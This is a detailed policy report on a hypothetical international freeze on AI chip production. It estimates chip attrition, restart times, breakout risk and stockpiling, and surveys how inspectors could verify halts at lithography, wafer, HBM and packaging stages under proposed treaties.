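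Idle chip plants would take time to restart. Their tools drift out of adjustment, and contamination builds up in vacuum chambers and gas lines. Engineers have to clean and recalibrate each machine, then run test wafers until the results are stable. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company took more than a month to return to normal output, even though the shutdown was brief and the plant still had all its staff. There is little public evidence on how long an advanced plant would need after several years idle.

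Lost skill would show up mainly as defects. For a given density of random defects D, the share of dies on a wafer that work is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die. Large AI dies suffer most. Epoch AI gives an example in which a defect density that spares 70% of phone-sized dies of 137 square millimetres would spare only about 12% of dies of 800. Doubling the defect density squares the yield. If 60% of an AI designer's dies worked before a freeze and the restarted plant made twice as many defects, only 36% would work, and the first year's output would come to about 37% of the old stock instead of 61% (own arithmetic).

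The amount of skill lost depends on which plants the freeze closes. If the parties closed only advanced packaging and HBM stacking, the logic plants would keep making phone and computer processors with the same engineers and tools, and memory makers would keep making ordinary memory. Closing only those two steps would therefore do the least economic damage but also allow the fastest restart.

Restarting production would favour the United States. If it received its usual 72% of a year's output at the pre-freeze rate, it would gain about 22 million H100e, while China would make about 1 million. Five years into a freeze with 3% losses, one such year of production would widen the American lead over China from 7 to 1 to about 10 to 1 (own arithmetic). China would therefore have more reason to fear an American restart than the United States would have to fear a Chinese one, and would probably be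 the side demanding stricter controls on idle plants.

But the American advantage depends on other countries. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, and two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean. The United States could not restart the supply chain alone, whereas China controls nearly all of the smaller chain that Huawei uses, except for foreign memory and equipment.

### A sudden jump when the freeze ends

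Critics worry that researchers would keep improving algorithms during a freeze, so when chip production resumed, developers could combine years of better methods with many new chips. AI would then advance suddenly, and governments would have less time to react than if progress had been steady.

The danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when restrictions end is smaller for a production freeze than for a limit on training runs alone. If governments banned large runs for five years but let chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be almost 100 times larger by the end, and a developer could use all of it the day the ban lifted. With production frozen, those chips would not exist, and neither would most of the plants needed to make them. The first year of restarted output would lift the stock to about 1.5 times its pre-freeze level. Developers would also have been using better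 algorithms on existing chips throughout the freeze, so much of the progress from those algorithms would have arrived gradually.

New chip designs could make the jump bigger when production resumes. If designers kept working during a freeze, the first new chips might be several generations ahead of the last old ones. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's claim that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. A chip 2.5 times as powerful, about the step from the H100 to the B200, would raise the first year's output from 61% of the old stock's computing power to about 150%, assuming the plants could make as many of them.

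Supporters of a freeze reply that governments can lift it in steps. Five years of 3% annual losses would shrink a stock of 50 million H100e to about 43 million. To let the stock grow by 25% in the first year after the freeze, governments would allow about 12 million H100e of new production, compared with about 30 million in the year before the freeze (own arithmetic). They could then raise the limit each year, and stop if new models proved dangerous.

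The reply works if the parties end the freeze together. If the agreement collapses because of cheating or a crisis, nobody will keep to a schedule, and each side will build as fast as it can. The size of the jump then depends on how many plants are ready to run. Parties that worry about collapse should therefore prefer to dismantle production lines, even though this makes recovery slower and more expensive if the freeze ends well.

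### Switching chips off or destroying them

Parties who wanted a quick reduction could switch chips off under inspection or destroy them. The table compares what it would take to halve the usable stock and then restore it. The times for switching off and destroying chips are rough judgements, and the restoration times for lost chips assume that plants can still run at their old rate.

| Measure | Time to halve usable capacity | Time to restore it |
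|---|---|---|
| Production freeze, 3% lost a year | 23 years | About 15 months |
| Switching off half the chips, left in place | Days to weeks | Days |
| Switching off half the chips, moved to sealed storage | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Destroying half the chips | Weeks to months | About 15 months |

The 15 months consist of five months until the first new chips appear and ten months to make enough of them (own arithmetic). Rebuilding after attrition would take much longer than that, because the plants would hardly be in working order after 23 years without production. Destroying chips would hit the same limit only if the parties also froze production, because otherwise the owners could buy replacements.

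Switching chips off is much faster than waiting for them to fail, and the owners can use the chips again if the agreement ends well. But it is weak against breakout, because a government that expelled the inspectors could have a large cluster running again within days if the chips were still in their racks. Moving them to sealed storage would force the government to reinstall them, which took cloud companies from a few weeks to several months in 2025. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the stored chips were real and that none were missing.

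Idle chips would last longer than chips in use, because electromigration stops without current and the solder joints go through fewer heating cycles. Corrosion like that on the Titan supercomputer's boards could continue, but a dry warehouse would prevent most of it. Few stored chips would wear out, so a treaty that combined a freeze with switching off many chips would preserve much of the computing capacity it was supposed to reduce.

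Destruction is the only one of the three that is both quick and hard to undo. It also lets the parties choose the ratio between their capacities, whereas equal attrition keeps the United States at about seven times China's capacity forever. If the two agreed on 2 to 1 and China kept all of its 5 million H100e, the United States could reach that ratio by destroying 26 million of its 36 million. A Chinese government might much prefer this to a freeze that locked in its disadvantage, but an American one would find it much harder to accept. At the H100's price of about $25,000, the destroyed chips would be worth around $650 billion new, and somewhat less at the lower cost per unit of computing power of later models (own arithmetic).

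## How a halt in chip production would be verified

The fabs that make processor dies for AI also make them for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, often on the same machines in the same week. These fabs would keep running during a freeze on accelerators, so inspectors would have to verify that they weren't making any, which is much harder than verifying that a plant is shut down.

AI uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging but only a small share of advanced logic. Governments could therefore close most HBM and packaging lines and check that they stayed closed. They would probably leave the logic fabs open and check their output.

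| Step | Who does it in 2026 | What inspectors could check | What they would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for the finest patterns, ASML and Nikon for the generation before | Location of each machine, number of wafers exposed | No missing machines or unexplained use |
| Processor dies | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind; SMIC in China | Masks, wafer counts, sample wafers | No accelerators |
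| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT in China is trying to catch up | Stacking lines, stores of finished memory | No activity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller capacity at Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor; separate firms in China | Bonding lines, deliveries of HBM | Little or no activity |
| Testing | Chipmakers and contract test firms | Test programs, counts of tested parts | No accelerators |

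Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this concentration is what makes monitoring production feasible.

### Lithography machines

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular servicing by specialists. ASML sells a few dozen a year, so a register of every EUV machine in the world would be short, and ASML could supply most of it from its own records.

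The machines' logs would also give inspectors a second count of wafers. Suppose a plant that makes 100,000 wafers a month secretly turned 1% of them into accelerators. Each wafer on what the industry calls the 5-nanometre process needs around 14 EUV exposures, and one machine exposes roughly 200 wafers an hour. The 1,000 secret wafers would take one machine about 70 hours a month. The whole plant would make about 1.4 million exposures a month, so inspectors would notice the 14,000 secret ones only if the logs and the declared output normally agreed to within 1% (own arithmetic).

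A register of EUV machines would not cover China's leading fab company, SMIC. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and SMIC makes its most advanced chips with the previous generation of machines by exposing some layers of each chip several times. Chinese fabs own large numbers of these older machines and use most of them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Inspectors would have to monitor many more machines, each with a legitimate use. China may eventually have its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that had not yet produced working chips.

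### Masks, wafers and samples

Making a modern chip requires dozens of masks, one or more for each layer, so inspectors could require fabs to register every set of masks before using it. An accelerator has a distinctive layout, with large blocks of identical circuits for multiplying matrices and connections for HBM along the edges. Scher and colleagues think these features make today's AI chips easy to tell from phone chips, although they expect designs to change.

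Die size can help inspectors identify AI chips, but it isn't reliable on its own. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once and about six times the size of a typical phone processor. But AMD's MI300X accelerator spreads its computing circuits over eight smaller dies, each roughly as big as a phone processor, so an inspector who looked only for large dies would miss it. Transistor count isn't reliable either, since Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion.

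The US government has already tried a version of this check. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told fabs to presume that a customer's advanced chip was an AI chip needing a licence unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouched for it. An approved packager could overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The department wrote the rule after a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, matched one found inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, and Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei. TSMC had the masks in its own plant but did not catch the die in time. However, it was checking customers' paperwork and had no treaty to enforce.

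Registered masks don't help if a plant also uses unregistered ones. A full set fits in a few small cases. Inspectors would need to account for wafers as well:

blank wafers bought = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + change in wafers held or in process

A handful of firms supply most blank wafers, so inspectors could compare their sales with each plant's records. The obvious way for a plant to hide production would be to write off good wafers as ruined, so inspectors would have to see scrapped wafers destroyed.

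The wafer count has to be precise because each wafer holds so much computing capacity. About 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer. If 60% of them work, each wafer yields enough dies for 19 of Nvidia's B200s, which use two each. Those 19 chips are equivalent to nearly 50 H100e. A plant that diverted 12,000 wafers a year, 1% of its output in the example above, could make about 580,000 H100e. Those chips could perform a training run of 10^27 operations in about three weeks (own arithmetic).

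Random samples are probably the best protection. If a share p of the wafers in a plant carries accelerators and inspectors examine n wafers chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a fab's wafers carry AI accelerators, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one wafer in a thousand does, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance (own arithmetic). They would also have to pick the wafers themselves, anywhere in the fab and without warning. That is practical in a modern fab, where an automated system moves wafers in sealed boxes and records where each box is.

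By inspecting wafers, inspectors could verify a complete freeze more easily than a cap, because a single wafer of accelerator dies would prove that a freeze had been violated. To verify a cap, they would need to count the wafers and also know how many dies on each one work, which chipmakers guard closely.

### Memory, packaging and testing

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts as ordinary memory. The manufacturer drills thousands of tiny holes through each die, fills them with copper, and bonds 8 to 16 dies into a stack. The drilling and bonding take place on separate lines, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could keep making memory for phones and computers while the HBM lines were sealed. Inspectors could do much of their monitoring with cameras and seals. Some high-capacity server memory also uses drilled and stacked dies, so governments would have to either allow its production under inspection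 or halt it too.

Closing HBM lines would also make it harder to benefit from cheating at a logic fab. A B200 carries eight stacks of HBM, so turning the 12,000 diverted wafers into B200s would take about 1.8 million stacks (own arithmetic). The cheating state could hardly buy that many if the three big makers had stopped production. It would have to use memory stockpiled before the freeze, run a secret HBM line, or design an accelerator that doesn't need HBM.

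AI chips can be made without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cerebras, an American company, sells an AI processor the size of a whole wafer that keeps its working memory on the silicon, and TSMC makes it without HBM or CoWoS packaging. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for running AI models that has 128 gigabytes of the cheaper memory used in gaming cards. Such chips are at a disadvantage for much AI work, but a freeze that closed only the HBM lines would make them far more attractive. Inspectors at the logic fabs would have to stop production of these chips.

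A secret packaging line is more plausible than a secret logic fab, which is a reason not to rely on monitoring packaging alone. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging comes close in scale or yield, but someone who wants 50,000 illegal accelerators can accept slow work and many ruined parts. The machines for joining dies are also cheaper and easier to obtain than those for making them, and a much older fab can print the interposer's coarse circuits.

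Chipmakers test dies on the wafer and again after packaging. Two firms, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, make most of the machines for testing advanced logic. Each chip design needs its own test program, and the machines record how many parts passed. Inspectors could use the programs to find undeclared designs and the pass counts to check claims about scrap. They would also need to watch repair workshops at this stage, since these could pass off newly made accelerators as rebuilt ones. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken AI chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission.

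### Gaming cards and other borderline chips

Any treaty would need a legal definition of an accelerator, and some products would be hard to classify. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 42% as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million of them would have the theoretical speed of 420,000 H100s. Each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that let data-centre chips work together. But Nvidia puts the same processor die on a professional card with 96 gigabytes, and sells a version of that card for servers, so inspectors at the fab could not tell which product a die was for.

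*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adopts the definition of an AI chip in American export controls, which depends on the chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centres. This definition excludes most gaming cards, which suits an agreement that mainly tracks large clusters. It would leave a gap in a freeze, because gaming cards would be the fastest new chips anyone could legally buy, and companies cut off from accelerators would have money to spend on them.

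A lower performance threshold would cover more products, but designers would then build chips just below it. When the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023 to cover the RTX 4090, Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China. Workshops in China have also refitted gaming cards with twice their original memory. A better rule for a freeze might limit several properties, such as speed, memory and the bandwidth between chips, and cap the total number of gaming cards that exceed a certain speed.

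Chips for cars and robots raise the same difficulty. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that Tesla's coming chips would serve its vehicles and robots and also be "pretty good for training". Samsung has a contract to make one of them in Texas. Inspectors could easily recognise such a chip, but negotiators would have to decide whether to allow it.

### The tracking rules in MIRI's draft treaty

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed rules for production so far. The draft's technical body would track AI chips from the fabrication of the dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a monitored data centre. A plant whose output the body could not track would have to stop producing AI chips until tracking was possible. The Executive Council, led by the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips members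 made each year, so that no member built up enough capacity for a fast breakout.

Members could normally sell AI chips to one another under tracking, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the approval of the whole Executive Council. This is because a state could join, build up a supply chain and then leave. States outside the agreement normally could not buy either, and would need permission even to buy advanced non-AI chips.

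Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips and decided against it because of the benefits those chips could bring. They note that a ban would still require monitoring, to make sure that plants were closed or making only other chips. Most of Article VI of their draft could therefore be used for a freeze, but the clause that ends monitoring once a plant shuts down or switches to other products under supervision would need to change. In a freeze, a fab that had switched to phone chips could switch back, so inspectors would have to stay.

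One cited precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors stand guard for thirteen years outside plants that had made the banned missiles. The inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the plant and sometimes X-ray them. Guarding the gate works much less well for chips, because a standard box of 25 finished wafers weighs under ten kilograms and could hold the dies for about 1,200 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the fab, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do in nuclear plants.

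The most important fabs are in Taiwan, which few states recognise and which China claims, but this need not prevent inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China would presumably want to send its own inspectors into TSMC, which the nuclear agreement never had to provide for.

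The draft leaves the hardest definitions, including what counts as an AI chip and which plants inspectors must monitor, to an unwritten annex.

### Closing the fabs altogether

One option is to shut down every advanced logic fab. Barnett and colleagues think this could be verified with existing technology, since satellite images and electricity records would show whether a plant was operating. Their claim that rival states could check a moratorium "with ease" is fair if the moratorium covers all cutting-edge chips. If fabs stay open to make chips for phones and laptops, satellite images would not show whether they were also making AI accelerators.

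An idle fab must keep its clean rooms ventilated and many of its machines powered if it is to restart within months, so it still uses a lot of electricity. Power records would easily distinguish it from a fab at full output, but less easily from one making a few hundred wafers a month. Inspectors would still have to visit unless the fab was powered down or stripped of its machines.

Stopping all advanced logic production would be too costly except in an emergency. AI chips make up about 12% of that output, so a full closure would stop about seven times as much other production as AI production (own arithmetic). A government might accept that for a few weeks while inspectors moved in, but probably not for the years it would take existing chips to wear out.

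Closing only the plants that make AI dies has become harder. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants supported. Nvidia's Rubin chips instead use the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC also uses to make processors for phones and laptops.

### What the studies conclude

Two of the studies grade individual measures by how ready they are.

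| Measure | Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Barnett and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting working fabs | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Shutting fabs down in a way others can check | Not rated | High |
| Finding undeclared or new fabs | High, under 1 year | High |
| Tracking or restricting equipment and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |

Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers, but their grades for fab inspections differ, largely because the grading scales differ. Scher and Thiergart grade a measure "high" when it faces no major technical obstacle, and they assume that governments are fully committed and that staff are easy to find. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Barnett and colleagues grade a measure "medium" when putting it into practice would take significant effort. Inspecting a fab requires no new technology,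 but it does require people who understand fabs, most of whom work for chipmakers.

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for secret data centres. By their count, fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres. Their estimate of how long plant inspections would take covers checks on capacity, unauthorised production and inventories, using visits, cameras and interviews.

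Koopmanschap and Barten are the most confident. They expect that chip tracking, transfer controls and halts at untracked fabs would be enough today to keep new chips under control. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, because so few plants would have to close. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, leaving out commercial and legal obstacles, consumer GPUs, and how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. These omissions matter a lot for verification, because a government may refuse to admit inspectors to a fab that would be technically easy to inspect.

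In a comparison of eight earlier proposals for AI agreements, six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include production caps. One of the eight, a 2025 scheme by Mauricio Baker and colleagues with six layers of verification, includes production tracking but not fab inspections. Most of this literature is about making sure that chips are not used for anything forbidden, so researchers have had little reason to work out how to prove that nobody is making them.

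Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, focus on data centres and leave the details of supply-chain monitoring to others. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even those uses. A freeze avoids most of the problems raised by the last two, because fab inspectors don't need to know how the chips are used. The first two make a freeze harder to verify, because fewer illegal chips would be enough to matter.

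### Trade secrets

Harack and colleagues doubt that states would let rivals verify how their most advanced chips are made. TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to secrets that an inspection could reveal, and their home governments would treat a leak as a threat to the economy and perhaps to military security. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless someone develops an inspection method that protects the secrets.

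Nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector who took one finished chip apart therefore could not be sure that the next one had no hidden changes.

This is a serious obstacle for treaties that rely on trusted circuits inside the chip, where one altered chip could defeat the system. It matters less for a freeze, because inspectors would be looking for thousands of wafers covered in accelerator dies, and they can cut open a phone chip with little loss. They could also learn a good deal from coarse evidence that doesn't reveal how a fab makes its transistors, such as the outline of the dies on a wafer, X-rays of finished packages and the absence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

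The masks are the most sensitive item. One possible compromise is for the designer to give inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each mask file before production. This is a short code computed from the file that would later show whether anyone had altered it. Inspectors could then ask to see a few small areas of the pattern, chosen at random. This would limit leaks, but Apple, Qualcomm and other firms that sell no accelerators would still face inspections meant for Nvidia. They might accept inspectors from a third country more readily. Harack and colleagues note that work on the inspection equipment for the 1987 missile treaty began years before governments signed it, and fabs have had no comparable preparation.

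### Older processes and secret fabs

A freeze limited to the newest nodes would leave many more plants outside it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which were made on a 12-nanometre process. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and uses more than three times as much energy for the same work (own arithmetic). A company would have little reason to choose it, but a government that cannot get anything better might. American export controls already treat 16 and 14 nanometres as the start of advanced logic. A treaty with the same limit would cover fabs run by firms such as GlobalFoundries and UMC, which make large numbers of chips for cars, radios and networks.

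Building a secret fab for frontier AI chips is not feasible today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because such a plant is too large and complex, needing EUV lithography machines or many older ones, a steady supply of specialised chemicals and spare parts, and experienced engineers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, so governments could check that none of them had moved to a secret project. Harack and colleagues add that a country's money and engineers are limited, so the more it puts into declared plants, the less it has for hidden ones.

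Koopmanschap and Barten warn that secret fabs become more practical as the computing power needed for a violation falls. To perform 10^27 operations within a year, a violator would need about 32,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, whose dies would fit on roughly 830 wafers. If better algorithms kept cutting the requirement to a third each year, the same result would take about 130 H100s, or four wafers, after five years (own arithmetic). A research institute's pilot line can make four wafers, so inspectors would have to cover laboratories as well as factories. Sampling in a big fab would be almost useless for detecting so small a diversion.

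By that time, however, a cheater would have little need for a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail before the search for fabs does, because a fab remains bigger and easier to find than the small cluster of chips needed for a dangerous training run. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. The freeze would still stop large numbers of new chips from being made, but verification at the fabs could no longer rule out such a run.

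Inspectors would also have to add newly declared fabs to their list as the industry grows. For example, Rapidus, a Japanese company backed by its government, plans to begin mass production on a 2-nanometre process in 2027.

### A state that stays outside

If China refused to join the freeze, the members would have no inspectors at SMIC, CXMT or the packaging plants that serve Huawei. They could still watch the sites by satellite, track purchases of machines and materials, recruit informants and take apart chips that reached the market. These methods can show that a state is making accelerators, but only roughly how many. They can also detect production late. The public had no confirmation that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips in volume until a teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023.

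Members could slow chip production in a state outside the agreement more easily than they could count its chips. Chinese fabs still use many foreign machines, which need parts and servicing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could then bar them from renting chips in member states. But a state that already had its own fabs, memory makers and tool companies could keep making chips at a lower volume, and cutting it off would give it more reason to replace the foreign machines.

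The draft lets members make and own AI chips under monitoring without other states trying to stop them, which Scher and colleagues count as a reason to join. A freeze would largely remove this incentive, because a new member would have to close its AI chip production lines on the day it signed. A state with few chips and growing production would give up more than one with a large stock, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to computing capacity in other members' data centres.

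## How stockpiling would work, and what could limit it

Governments would need months or years to negotiate a freeze, and companies and states could spend that time stockpiling chips. Some would buy finished accelerators before the cut-off. Others might store processor dies, memory and spare boards to assemble later, or leave part of their stock undeclared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues note that a party trying to cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect. Secret fabs for frontier chips are not feasible today, so a cheater would most likely rely on chips and parts made before the freeze.

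### Buying ahead of the cut-off

One month of notice before the freeze adds more capacity than attrition removes in most of a year. The table assumes the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year until the freeze begins (own arithmetic).

| Notice before the freeze | Growth of the stock | Time to undo it, 9% lost a year | Time to undo it, 3% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 10 months | 2.5 years |
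| 3 months | 26% | 2.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 58% | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 150% | 9.7 years | 30 years |

The one-year row may be too high, because chipmakers would have little reason to build plants that the freeze would soon close. But even if output stayed at its rate at the start of the notice period, the stock would grow by about 90% in a year. If attrition then removed 9% of the stock each year, it would take about seven years to undo that growth.

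Buyers could not speed up production much either. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, a March 2026 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that TSMC's most advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were all oversubscribed. Some customers were offering TSMC twice the usual price for wafers. SK Hynix and Micron were building new memory plants but did not expect mass production before 2027. The main spare capacity was in ordinary memory, and Nvidia reportedly planned to cut output of some gaming cards by 30–40% to free memory for AI chips.

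A rush to buy would mostly raise prices and change who ended up with the chips. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s, about three times Nvidia's reported stock at the time. Most of the buying before a freeze would probably be legal and open. Chip rental prices would probably rise once production stopped, so a cloud company would have a good commercial reason to stock up even if it planned to declare every chip.

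American export controls are the best evidence of how buyers behave before a cut-off. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced limits on selling HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million they think China obtained in total. Those 7 million stacks were enough for about 860,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or roughly 660,000 H100e (own arithmetic). Reports of the coming rule had circulated for months, so buyers also had time to prepare before the announcement.

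Chinese firms also stockpiled chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues report that the memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist, which had still not happened by September 2025. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls about six months late or not at all, and Chinese fabs placed rush orders in the meantime. For a freeze, stored tools matter less than stored chips, because inspectors can seal a fab even after its machines are installed. Stored tools matter more if the state later leaves the agreement.

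The evidence on finished chips is weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between their launch in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. Nobody has published how much of that was ordinary demand and how much was a hedge against the ban.

### Backdating the cut-off

Governments often apply a tax change from the day they announce it, so that nobody can rush to avoid it. The parties to a freeze could do the same by announcing at the start of talks that any accelerator made after that date would have to go into sealed storage or be destroyed once the treaty took effect. Buyers who believed the announcement would have much less reason to stock up.

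The main problem is cost. If the world had 50 million H100e when talks began and the stock kept growing at its recent rate, the world would make another 75 million during a year of talks. At about $14,600 per H100e, the price of Nvidia's B200, those chips would cost around $1.1 trillion. If the talks took three months, the chips made in that time would cost about $190 billion (own arithmetic). Owners would demand compensation, and governments would be tempted to drop the rule as the bill grew. Buyers who expected governments to give in would keep ordering chips.

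A backdated rule also depends on knowing when each chip was made. Chipmakers keep such records, but a government could press its own manufacturers to alter them. An interim halt to packaging and HBM production during the talks would avoid both problems, but the parties would have to agree to it before agreeing on anything else.

### Parts waiting for assembly

The number of accelerators that a party can build from stored parts depends on the scarcest one:

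finished chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (chips the packaging lines can assemble)

Huawei built the largest known stockpile of AI chip parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei's 13 million HBM stacks were enough for about 1.6 million. Either store could therefore supply more than 1 million H100e (own arithmetic), about as much as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. By then, however, Huawei had already used many of these parts.

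The balance between dies and memory changed when SMIC began making Ascend dies in large numbers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips, because it would not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for more. This supports watching HBM most closely in a freeze, since a party with plenty of dies can do little without it unless it is willing to use designs with slower, ordinary memory.

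Outsiders also found it hard to tell how long the stockpiles would last. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of foreign memory by the end of the year. Epoch AI's later estimate has Huawei still using it in 2026. The stockpile may have been larger than Patel and colleagues thought, or smuggling may have added to it.

Parts and finished chips can also pile up without anyone planning it. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that 700,000 H20s intended for Chinese customers were idle after the Chinese government told companies to stop buying them. The article mentions only thousands of finished dies at the packaging firm Amkor, so most of the 700,000 may not have been complete accelerators. Even if all of them were complete, they would equal only about 105,000 H100e.

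Nvidia's unsold H200s were a bigger reserve. IFP estimated that there were about 950,000 in March 2026, assuming that Nvidia had sold none of the 700,000 reported in late 2025 or the 250,000 it had made since. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so this stock equaled nearly 5% of all the capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's totals cover only chips that designers have sold, so a treaty that started from those totals would miss the unsold H200s.

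Inspectors could limit stockpiling by counting dies, memory and finished chips together, at chipmakers and packaging firms as well as in data centres. They could check these counts against the shipping records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makers, because each accelerator design uses a fixed number of HBM stacks. A party that hid 100,000 B200s, which use eight stacks each, would have to account for about 800,000 stacks. Packaging plants do ruin some memory, so inspectors would need to know the normal rate of waste, or a party could hide a stockpile by overstating its losses.

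Spare boards are harder to forbid, because operators need them to keep damaged servers running. A 5% reserve on a stock of 50 million H100e would be 2.5 million H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in under five days. Inspectors could keep the spares under seal and release one for each dead board an owner handed in. Even then, if 3% of chips failed each year, the reserve would let owners replace every failed chip for about 20 months before the stock began to shrink (own arithmetic).

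### Why undeclared chips matter more with time

If a party hides 5% of the original stock in a warehouse and declares the rest, the declared chips wear out in use while the hidden ones barely age. The table shows how large the hidden stock becomes relative to the declared one. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume no losses in storage.

| What happens to the declared chips | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
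|---|---|---|---|
| 3% lost a year | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 9% lost a year | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Half of each batch worn out by age 5, which leaves 31% of declared chips after 5 years | 5% | 17% | More than 500% |
| All retired at 5 years | 5% | No declared chips left | No declared chips left |

In the third row, fewer than half of the declared chips still work after five years because they were already months or years old when the freeze began. The last row would apply if the treaty required parties to retire every chip at five years old. This rule would shrink the declared stock faster, but it would also give a much larger advantage to anyone who had cheated. A party that suspected its rival of hiding chips would have good reason to reject it.

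The effect is much weaker at the loss rates that seem likely in a freeze. At 3% a year, the hidden share rises only from 5% to 6% in five years. Which country hides chips matters more. If the United States hid 5% of a stock of 36 million H100e, that would be 1.8 million, more than a third of China's 5 million. If China hid 5% of its stock, that would be 250,000, less than 1% of the American total. China would therefore have more to fear from small errors in the inventory, and would probably ask for stricter checks.

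Better algorithms would also make a hidden stock of chips more dangerous, even if it didn't grow. Today a secret cluster of 10,000 H100e running at half its rated speed would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. If methods improved threefold a year, then after five years the same cluster could get the same result in about five days. If they improved half as fast, it would need about 75 days (own arithmetic). A ban on algorithmic research would limit this danger far more than anything inspectors could do about chips ageing.

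### How long chips keep in storage

Stored chips avoid most of the wear that comes from use, and dry, sealed packaging limits corrosion, the main remaining danger. Distributors of discontinued electronics routinely sell parts that have spent ten years or more in such packaging. An accelerator board is larger and more complicated than most of those parts, and nobody has published test results for AI accelerators after many years in storage. Loss rates well below 1% a year still seem likely.

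Old chips would also keep most of their value in a freeze. According to IFP, Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that much of the capacity on cloud companies' Ampere chips, the six-year-old generation that includes the A100, was sold out.

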